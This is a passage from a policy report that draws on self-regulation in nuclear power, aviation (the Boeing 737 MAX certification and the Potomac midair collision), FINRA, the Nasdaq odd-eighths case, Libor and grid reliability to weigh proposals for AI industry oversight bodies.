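Fewer inspections would save money and may do little harm at a plant that INPO knows well. But INPO built its record while backed by a strong regulator, so that record is poor evidence of what it could do with a weaker one. INPO also can't vouch for companies that don't join. Insurers may eventually lead some of them to join, since they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

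## Aviation: delegated certification and shared safety data

The NRC accepts INPO's judgement of training programmes but inspects reactors itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, goes further and lets manufacturers' employees certify much of what their companies build. The agency also takes part in a separate scheme in which it, airlines, manufacturers and unions pool safety data and agree on what to fix. An AI regulator modelled on the FAA, such as the one Amodei favours, could copy either arrangement, but only the data-pooling scheme resembles a consortium.

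### Certifiers on the manufacturer's payroll

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, someone has to check that each part of the design meets the FAA's rules, inspect each finished plane and issue its airworthiness certificate. The FAA lets Boeing do many of these tasks under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. The employees who do them belong to what FAA (2026) calls "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". According to Air Freight News, a 2024 report put their number at more than 1,000. Only a few dozen FAA staff supervised the group while it was certifying the 737 MAX.

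Under an older system, the FAA chose individual engineers at each manufacturer, and they reported to the agency on certification. When Boeing's present certification unit began work in 2009, the FAA approved its procedures, but Boeing picked the members, paid them and decided their promotions. An engineer who refused to approve a design could delay a Boeing product while depending on Boeing for protection.

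Delegation gives the FAA the benefit of insiders' knowledge and saves money. In March 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency was defending its own practice when it gave that estimate, and it could take back only the riskiest decisions.

### What the FAA was not told about the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added flight control software, called MCAS, so that the plane would still handle like its predecessors. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, killing 157. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*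 reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down in both crashes because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash.

Boeing had divided the certification work into plans, each setting out how the company would show that some part of the plane met the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing's unit also took over responsibility for approving MCAS.

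Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. At first the software could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. The final version could move it by 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speed. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn still thought it operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

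Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MCAS software seem unimportant. If the FAA judged the MAX similar enough to older 737s, pilots could switch to it after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. House investigators also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds.

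### Was delegation to blame?

In October 2019, an international panel of regulators found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because it knew too little about the software and had only "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority. The panel's own report, Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), still accepts that the FAA can delegate a great deal without compromising safety, as long as it stays closely involved.

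The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff after an 18-month investigation, is harsher. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the main causes it lists include production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment and "conflicted representation", meaning that the certifying employees served both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the certifying employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

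A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating.

All three inquiries can be right about part of the problem. An agency that certifies aircraft itself still depends on the manufacturer to explain the design, so ending delegation would not have stopped Boeing from misleading the officials in charge of training. But delegation left the FAA with fewer people who understood MCAS well enough to notice that Boeing's explanations were out of date. It also relied on Boeing employees to raise concerns when they had reason to fear doing so.

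The FAA's response to the first crash was a separate failure, one it can't blame on Boeing concealing the danger. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

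### The reform law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law made several changes for manufacturers of large airliners:

- The FAA must approve each engineer that a manufacturer selects for its certifying unit.
- Managers face penalties if they interfere with the unit's work, and its members can talk directly to the FAA.
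- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's direct command.
- The FAA cannot delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The law also required a panel of outside experts to examine how such units worked. The panel's February 2024 report found that Boeing had reorganized its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but managers could still punish certifying engineers through salary decisions and the rankings that determined who would be furloughed first. Legal protection had evidently not made the engineers independent of the company. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

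On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The plane was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the cover for a repair without recording it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also criticized the FAA's inspections and audits.

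The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so it had issued this plane's certificate itself, only a few months before the accident. This counts against treating the accident as another failure of delegation, as is sometimes done. By the time the FAA issued the certificate, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts were missing. An inspector who sees only the finished product may miss mistakes made during production, whoever employs that inspector.

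The FAA has since restored much of Boeing's authority. In 2022 it had renewed the company's delegation for three years instead of the usual five, and it renewed it for another three in May 2025. That September, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 planes. Over eight months, the agency found that production quality was similar in Boeing's weeks and its own, so on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 planes.

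Alternating the weeks made this a better test than most in the field, because the same factories built both groups of planes. But it could not show how Boeing's certifiers would behave once nobody was comparing them with the FAA's. It also did not test the certification of a new design, which is the stage that failed with the MAX.

No other manufacturer inspected Boeing in this case. Airbus had much less to fear from a rival's accident than a nuclear utility did, because airlines and passengers blamed the crashes on Boeing, and in 2019 Airbus overtook it in deliveries. Delegation inside one firm therefore lacks the pressure between firms that makes a consortium attractive, and an AI developer's internal safety team would lack it too. Such a team needs outside protection and a regulator that understands the model well enough to question the team's findings.

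### Pooling reports of danger

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which government and industry run together, is much closer to a consortium. The FAA and the industry formed it in 1997, a year after two major crashes in the United States. Airbus, Boeing, engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions took part, according to a presentation by the team.

At first, the team's analysts listed what had gone wrong in past accidents and proposed changes that might have prevented each accident. The team scored the proposals by how much risk they would have removed and how practical they were, then put the best into a common plan. Members adopt these changes voluntarily, but the FAA expects airlines to consider the hazards the team identifies. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), an inspector can put an airline under closer surveillance if it has not done so.

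Accidents became too rare to learn much from, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry began combining records of ordinary flights in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, removes identifying details before it combines the airlines' data. ASIAS members accounted for 99 percent of American airline operations in 2016, according to NHTSA (2016). By 2024, the programme had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

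Much of the information comes from employees reporting their own mistakes. In a typical airline programme, representatives of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA review each report together. They generally respond to an honest mistake with training or a change in procedure. The FAA still takes legal action over recklessness, flagrant violations or a refusal to correct the problem.

In 2017, for instance, an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported it. The crew explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the report allowed the airport to deal with the hazard before it confused anyone else.

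The pool can also reveal problems with an earlier fix. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. ASIAS found from voluntary reports that false alarms were leading some pilots to take the warnings less seriously. With more examples to study than any single airline would have had, analysts worked out what was setting off the false alarms. The Safety Team adopted two changes, and pilots reported fewer false alarms.

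### Did pooling make flying safer?

The Safety Team originally aimed to reduce the fatal accident rate of American commercial aviation by 80 percent by 2007. The FAA reports that fatality risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The two figures measure different things, since an accident that kills one person counts as much as one that kills two hundred in the accident rate but not in fatality risk.

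The size of the claimed fall also depends on the baseline. No passenger died in an accident on a major American airline in 1998, so the claim cannot be based on comparing deaths in that year with deaths in 2008. It has to be based on an average or estimate that includes earlier accidents. Very bad years in the 1990s, notably 1996, would make the later fall look larger.

Flying was also becoming safer for other reasons. The FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. Ground-proximity warnings, one of the most successful improvements, were on the Safety Team's list, but the FAA also made them compulsory. The statistician Arnold Barnett has calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight, worldwide, has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. An 83 percent fall in ten years is considerably better than that trend, so the Safety Team may well have helped, but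 there were too few accidents to tell by how much.

The examples of particular hazards are more convincing than the total because they show how a report led to a fix and, for the false alarms, how the pooled data was then used to check that the fix worked.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

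Several systems had recorded close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports of close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
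| Flight tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

Of the 15,214 encounters, 85, or about two a month, brought a plane and a helicopter within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. Most of the 15,214 were not near-disasters. Pilots may legally pass close to another aircraft if they can see it and agree to keep clear, and the radar data do not show which encounters met those conditions.

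The pool had little data on near-collisions at low altitude, where the danger was greatest. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and ASIAS had used records of these instructions to find some risk near two bridges farther from the airport. But the equipment gives no such instructions close to the ground, where they would often be false alarms, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. Judged by these records, the airport looked fairly safe, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7. Milder alerts do occur at low altitude, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for the pool.

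The Army, whose helicopter was involved, did not participate in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, though military flights made up 79 percent of helicopter traffic on the nearby routes. It also had no programme for monitoring its own helicopters' flight data. On the stretch of river that included the collision site, almost half of the helicopter flights in one 13-month sample went above the height limit at some point. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines, but none with a military operator. Other helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

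### Why nobody moved the route

People at the airport had already identified the danger, though better data would have helped. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, controllers formed a working group and proposed moving the helicopter route away from the runway's approach path. Members recalled raising the idea again in later years, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not find any record of the requests or the replies, so the only evidence for them is the members' memories.

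In a later, better-documented proposal, the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft eventually collided. The FAA adopted other changes the group had suggested but left out the hotspots, because it used that term on its charts for dangers on the ground.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the NTSB's analysis of why the FAA's air traffic organization had not acted. Between June 2022 and May 2025, FAA software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review. Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls. The reviewers had mostly been checking whether anyone had broken a rule, but an encounter can be dangerous even when no one breaks a rule. The FAA also could not show that it had done the required annual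 reviews of the helicopter routes.

Controllers also had reasons to tolerate the problem. They were under pressure to keep traffic moving and were used to what one manager called "make it work". They had a confidential way to report hazards and said they were comfortable using it, but some other FAA employees feared retaliation. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Protecting people who report hazards does little good if managers don't respond to the reports.

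The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision included the FAA's placement of the route close to the runway's approach path and its failure to act on recommendations. It listed poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. In March 2025, less than two months after the collision, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts.

The FAA can send inspectors when an airline ignores a hazard, but here the FAA itself had approved the route and directed the traffic, so it had to correct its own mistake. An internal office oversaw its air traffic control, but no outside body had the power to make it act. An AI consortium that collected reports of failures would face the same difficulty if the remedy required its own managers or its supervising agency to admit a mistake. It would help to name someone who must answer each serious warning by a deadline, and to let outsiders see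 the answer.

The NTSB has recommended a public database of close encounters and prompt notice to everyone involved in one, but it has no power to order either. It had long urged the FAA to require cockpit equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied to one such recommendation that its existing requirements were adequate. In the NTSB's simulation, such a system would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and shown them where to look. The warning they actually received was only the words "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision.

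## Finance: self-regulatory organizations under a public agency

No outside body could make the FAA move its helicopter route. American finance has more layers of supervision. FINRA inspects stockbrokers, the SEC inspects FINRA, and GAO reviews the SEC's oversight of FINRA. Many proposals for AI, including the Hassabis plan, borrow from this arrangement, which has a record of almost ninety years, counting FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

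### How FINRA works

FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA employed roughly 4,000 people before it offered voluntary buyouts in 2025. Employee pay and benefits make up about two-thirds of its costs.

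Members supply most of the money. Some fees rise with a firm's income and others with trading volume. Exchanges and other regulators also pay FINRA to do work for them. In 2025 FINRA and its subsidiaries spent $1,716 million and took in $1,663 million in operating revenue, after $150 million in rebates to members. Investment returns more than covered the gap. Excluding its subsidiaries, FINRA expects revenue of $1,623 million in 2026 (FINRA 2026), compared with the $1,461 million it budgeted for 2025 (FINRA 2025). But it plans to cut operating expenses by roughly 10 percent from the 2025 budget.

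FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members: the chief executive, ten industry members and a larger number of public members (*Election Notice*, 2026). Firms elect seven of the ten industry members, with separate votes for small, midsize and large firms so that the biggest brokers cannot take every seat. The board appoints the public members from candidates its nominating committee proposes.

A firm or broker accused of breaking the rules can ask for a hearing before a FINRA panel, which often includes people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to a FINRA council. A firm or broker that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC must also approve FINRA's rules.

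### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

The worst scandal in this system happened when the SEC already had nearly all of those powers. In the early 1990s, American shares traded in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, a stock market that NASD owned, dealers posted one price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. They made their money from the difference, called the spread.

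William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Quotes for similar shares on other exchanges used all the eighths. If every price is an even eighth, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20¼ and immediately sold them at $20 would lose $250, compared with $125 if the spread were one eighth.

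Many dealers competed in each of these shares, and any of them could have won business by quoting an odd eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by the dealers' costs or the shares' characteristics, and suggested that the dealers had a tacit agreement.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. In a second paper, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had changed together. Spreads that reflected the real cost of dealing could hardly have halved overnight, although honest dealers might also have changed their habits to avoid suspicion.

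Other economists proposed a more innocent explanation. Brokers often sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price on the market, so a dealer who offered a better price might win few extra orders. This explains why dealers were reluctant to undercut each other, but not why they put pressure on those who did. Federal investigators obtained recordings of traders telephoning colleagues to complain about narrow quotes. In July 1996, 24 firms settled an antitrust case with the Justice Department without admitting wrongdoing. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

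The SEC censured NASD on 8 August 1996, finding that it had failed to investigate and enforce its rules adequately and that dealers had too much influence over it (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). The SEC's report also described NASD pursuing small day traders, whom the dealers disliked, more vigorously than it pursued the dealers. NASD had compulsory membership, a legal mandate and a federal supervisor, but it took two professors using public price data to expose the problem.

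### The reforms, and a request to undo one

NASD had already moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary that year, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. The SEC's order added 14 undertakings. NASD had to give independent and public members substantial representation in its governance and set up an internal audit office that reported to a committee with few industry members. It also promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. NASD had sold Nasdaq by 2006.

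The SEC also changed the trading rules, requiring dealers from January 1997 to show the public any customer's order that offered a better price than their own. The SEC phased in the rule by groups of shares, and the economist Michael Barclay and colleagues, including Christie and Schultz, found that spreads fell by about 30 percent in the first group. No comparable measurement exists for the changes to NASD's board, so the strongest evidence from the Nasdaq reforms concerns a rule that the SEC wrote itself.

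In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members on its board by one or two. The board would shrink to between 13 and 20 people, and public members would hold 41.7 to 47.4 percent of the seats other than the chief executive's. Industry members could also form the majority on the finance, regulatory policy and nominating committees, while only the audit committee would keep its public majority. The change to the nominating committee may matter most, because that committee proposes the public members.

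FINRA argues that it no longer owns a stock market, so the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order is gone. It also argues that professional staff make enforcement decisions and, according to Bureaucracy Times's summary, that members take no part in its independent adjudication. But according to FINRA's own annual report, representatives of firms can serve as adjudicators in certain disciplinary matters, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about members.

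Selling Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest but left the more basic one, which is that FINRA polices the firms that fund it. Nobody has shown that a public majority on the board makes FINRA stricter, and public members picked by the existing board may not be very independent anyway. But the main AI proposals rely on an independent majority to answer the charge of industry capture, and FINRA, the organization they copy, is now trying to give up its own public majority.

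### Brokers who offend again

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the records of about 1.2 million Americans registered as brokers or advisers at some point between 2005 and 2015. They counted as misconduct any sanction by a regulator, customer complaint that ended in a payment, or dismissal after allegations of wrongdoing. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

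About half of the offenders lost their jobs. Of those, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm where misconduct was already common. Misconduct was more frequent in places with many elderly or less educated people, who may be less likely to look up a broker's history.

In FINRA's defense, the study relied on FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, and a settled complaint is not proof of guilt. The study also can't show how brokers would behave without FINRA. But the database has gaps because brokers can ask arbitrators to erase complaints, though FINRA tightened the rules for this in 2023. FINRA also knew which brokers were risky. Its own economists reported in 2015 that the 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than half of the harm to investors.

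FINRA's main response was a rule for firms whose records show far more problems than those of similarly sized firms. Each year FINRA can label such a firm "restricted" and require it to deposit cash or securities that the firm cannot freely withdraw. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* predicted that the cost of the deposit would change firms' behaviour.

Before FINRA applied any "restricted firm" labels, it wrote to firms in 2022 offering them one chance to dismiss risky brokers within 30 days. Rozen, in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, later found that no firm carried the label. Lawyers for the firms told Rozen that their clients had worked hard to avoid it. In a 2023 release, the SEC named avoiding the label as one of the incentives the rule was meant to create, so an unused label could be a success if the dismissed brokers left the business, which would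 make investors safer. But if 44 percent of them were at another firm a year later, the rule may have mostly spread the risk thinly enough to keep every firm below the threshold.

### Falling penalties

FINRA's published statistics for 2016 look quite different from its latest ones:

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $173.8 million | $74.2 million |
| Restitution to customers | $27.9 million | $17.1 million |
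| People barred | 517 | 187 |
| People suspended | 727 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 24 | 1 |

Some of the fall has harmless causes. Membership shrank by about a sixth, and a few large cases can dominate the fines in any year. Fines in 2016 were a record. Firms may also be behaving better. The figures alone don't show whether conduct improved or enforcement weakened, and the same problem arises with the recent inspection results of the big audit firms.

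Investors' advocates consider FINRA's fines too small to deter a large firm. In 2025 FINRA returned about twice as much to its members in rebates as it fined them, though it paid the rebates because busy markets had brought in more fees than expected. Brokers complain that FINRA keeps the money from fines and so has a motive to impose them. FINRA answers that it pays for its operations mainly from fees. Its board must approve any use of fines, and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists the permitted purposes, including investor education, staff training and rebuilding depleted reserves. Fines came to less than 5 percent of operating revenue in 2025, so the motive can't be very strong.

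FINRA also says that it cannot prosecute anyone, and that it referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement in 2025. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reported in 2026 that FINRA seemed open to an outside review's proposals, which could give accused firms more chances to defend themselves early and make credit for cooperating easier to get.

### Who inspects the inspector

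After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress listed ten aspects of FINRA's work for the SEC to examine and told GAO to review the SEC's efforts every three years. GAO's findings give an unusually long view of how a public agency supervises an industry body:

- **2012.** The SEC had done little or nothing to examine FINRA's governance or its executives' pay, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*. The SEC explained that it had limited resources and had spent them on the departments that mattered most to investors.
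- **2015.** The SEC had by then inspected all ten areas. GAO checked how it carried out the inspections but did not verify what they found.
- **2018.** GAO made no recommendations.
- **2021.** GAO studied 69 SEC reviews. InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* reported that the SEC judged its own performance by tasks, such as holding meetings, and had no written procedure for deciding which of FINRA's faults to follow up. The SEC adopted procedures for ranking and monitoring its findings in 2022, GAO later confirmed.
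- **2024.** The SEC had begun 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in three years, GAO found, and these covered eight of the ten areas. It reported meeting its new targets, which included one for findings that FINRA agreed to correct.

GAO's reviews evidently prompted improvements, but GAO took nine years from its first review to discover that the SEC had no written method for deciding which faults to pursue. The target for agreed corrections is also a little odd, since an inspector can meet it by raising faults that FINRA won't dispute. GAO assessed the SEC's procedures, so good results would not mean that brokers treated their customers any better.

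An agency supervising a new AI body would probably start with oversight closer to the SEC's in 2012 than in 2024. In 2012, despite decades of experience, the SEC still left the self-regulatory organization's board and executives' pay largely unexamined.

### Libor

British banks ran a much looser system for Libor, a set of interest rates meant to measure what large banks in London paid to borrow from each other. Their trade association, the British Bankers' Association, published the rates every working day from 1986. By 2012, at least $300 trillion in loans and other contracts depended on them.

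Each bank on a panel estimated its own borrowing cost. For a panel of sixteen, the association's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. This method reduces the effect of a single false estimate but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the sixteen estimates run from 5.01 percent to 5.16 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 5.085. If the bank that would have reported 5.12 reports 5.00 instead, its figure is discarded, but the middle eight now run from 5.04 to 5.11 and average 5.075. On a $10 billion contract, that difference of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

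Banks cheated in two ways. From at least 2005, traders who stood to gain from a higher or lower rate asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to adjust them. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing rates to avoid looking weak. In April 2008 a Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not reporting honest figures, and the Wall Street Journal published doubts about Libor the same month. The New York Fed sent suggestions for reform to the Bank of England. The association reviewed Libor and made modest changes.

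The British Bankers' Association, which ran Libor, could do little to a bank that cheated, and the members of the committee that oversaw the rate came largely from the banks. The association had no legal mandate or government supervisor, and banks did not have to join it. Submitting a Libor estimate was not a regulated activity under British law. When British and American authorities fined Barclays about $450 million in June 2012, they had to rely on general rules about honest business and on laws against fraud and market manipulation. Penalties for all the banks eventually reached about $9 billion. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions for rigging interest rates because the judges had misdirected the juries, but the banks' settlements stood.

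Parliament made running Libor a regulated activity in 2013, and a subsidiary of an American exchange company took it over the next year. Supervision could not save Libor, because banks had almost stopped making the kind of loan it was supposed to measure, and even an honest estimate was largely guesswork. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would not compel banks to keep submitting estimates after 2021. Most Libor rates ended in 2021, and the last main dollar rates ended in June 2023. Central banks publish the replacement rates, such as SOFR in the United States, which are based on records of actual overnight loans.

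Libor is a useful precedent for AI companies' reports on their own models, because the lasting fix was to stop relying on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. The equivalent in AI would be to give testers direct access to models instead of collecting companies' assessments. Professors and journalists could question Libor and the Nasdaq quotes because both sets of figures were public. They won't be able to question an AI standards body's test results if the body keeps them secret for security reasons.

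### Steele's case for a limited role

The SEC's history supports the view of Steele, a former Treasury official, that self-regulation can be only part of regulating AI. According to the Cato Institute essay, Congress gave the SEC much more power over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their work had become clear. The Nasdaq case then showed that a self-regulator could still serve its members at the public's expense, and Libor is a worse example.

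The 2008 crisis fits Steele's argument less well. FINRA's main task is to police how brokers treat customers and markets, and it had no mandate over mortgage lending or the parent companies of investment banks. The SEC supervised five of those companies, including Lehman Brothers, under a programme they could leave at any time. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme in September 2008, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work". So the crisis is equally good evidence against leaving systemic risk to an industry body and against leaving it to a public agency that cannot compel firms to comply.

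Public supervisors also missed frauds. The SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fund for years and never investigated properly. FINRA missed another enormous fraud, at the Stanford group, although at least five sources had given it credible information. Putting a public agency above an industry body adds little when both miss the same problems.

Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, reaches a more favourable conclusion than Steele. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, credits Franklin Roosevelt's choice of self-regulation over nationalization with helping American capital markets outgrow Europe's. Europe also has many separate national markets and smaller private pension funds, so we can learn little about FINRA from the comparison. Gruver expects customers to shun AI products from outside a self-regulatory body, just as no investor would use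 a broker whom FINRA did not cover. But investors have little choice, because the law requires brokers to join.

Like Steele, Gruver worries that regulation could protect incumbents, but thinks the leading AI companies favour a government regulator because it would keep out newcomers. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and has about 3,200 now. Compliance costs probably drove out some small firms, but so did the financial crisis, falling commissions and brokers moving into investment advice, which FINRA doesn't regulate.

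## Electricity, offshore drilling and DNA synthesis

Since 2007, American power companies have had to obey a private body's rules, much as brokers must obey FINRA's. Before then, compliance was voluntary for power companies. Oil companies and DNA manufacturers have also founded joint safety bodies, but American law still doesn't require companies to join them.

### Electricity: voluntary rules become law

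In 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, utilities founded what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). Their grids are connected, so one company's failure can black out its neighbours' customers. NERC wrote rules for operating high-voltage lines, but it could not fine anyone for breaking them.

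On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees the company had not trimmed. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so operators did not realize they were losing lines, and the blackout spread to about 50 million people. An American and Canadian task force found that the company had broken several of NERC's rules, and its first recommendation was to make those rules binding. Bills to do this had existed since 1998, but Congress did not pass one until the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

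The act told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, to certify a single "electric reliability organization". FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) set out what an applicant had to show. That July the commission certified the council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, according to NERC. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007. A standard now goes through these steps:

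1. Industry experts draft it. Companies and other interested parties then vote in ten groups, such as owners of power lines, owners of power plants and large customers. The draft needs two-thirds of the vote, and a group with many voters counts for no more than a group with ten.
2. NERC's board of independent trustees adopts the draft and sends it to FERC.
3. FERC approves it or sends it back. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can't write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a particular subject.
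4. An approved standard binds every company that owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid, whether or not it is a member of NERC.
5. Regional bodies check compliance and propose penalties, which NERC reviews. FERC can then approve a penalty, change it, send it back or open its own case.

Sending a weak standard back can leave the industry with no binding rule. In 2008, FERC approved NERC's cybersecurity standards but ordered significant changes, according to FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security*.

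The industry vote can also prevent NERC from obeying FERC. In March 2010 FERC found that this had happened with a standard on how much power equipment can safely carry. The Energy Law Journal's *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* describes a wider loss of confidence at the time. FERC complained that NERC was ignoring its orders or carrying them out too slowly, and proposed to redefine which parts of the grid the standards covered. NERC then adopted a rule that lets its board override a failed vote to carry out a FERC order. The board first used it in 2024, for a standard on solar, wind and battery plants.

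The 2005 act allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments had raised the limit to about $1.6 million by 2025. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, or about $79,000 each. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, but the press identified it as Duke Energy. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout that had cut power to nearly a million customers.

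Trees now rarely grow into major power lines, which suggests that NERC can enforce a clear rule against a known cause of blackouts. North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but this is weaker evidence because the Northeast also went 38 years between its two largest blackouts when the rules were voluntary.

### The Texas freeze

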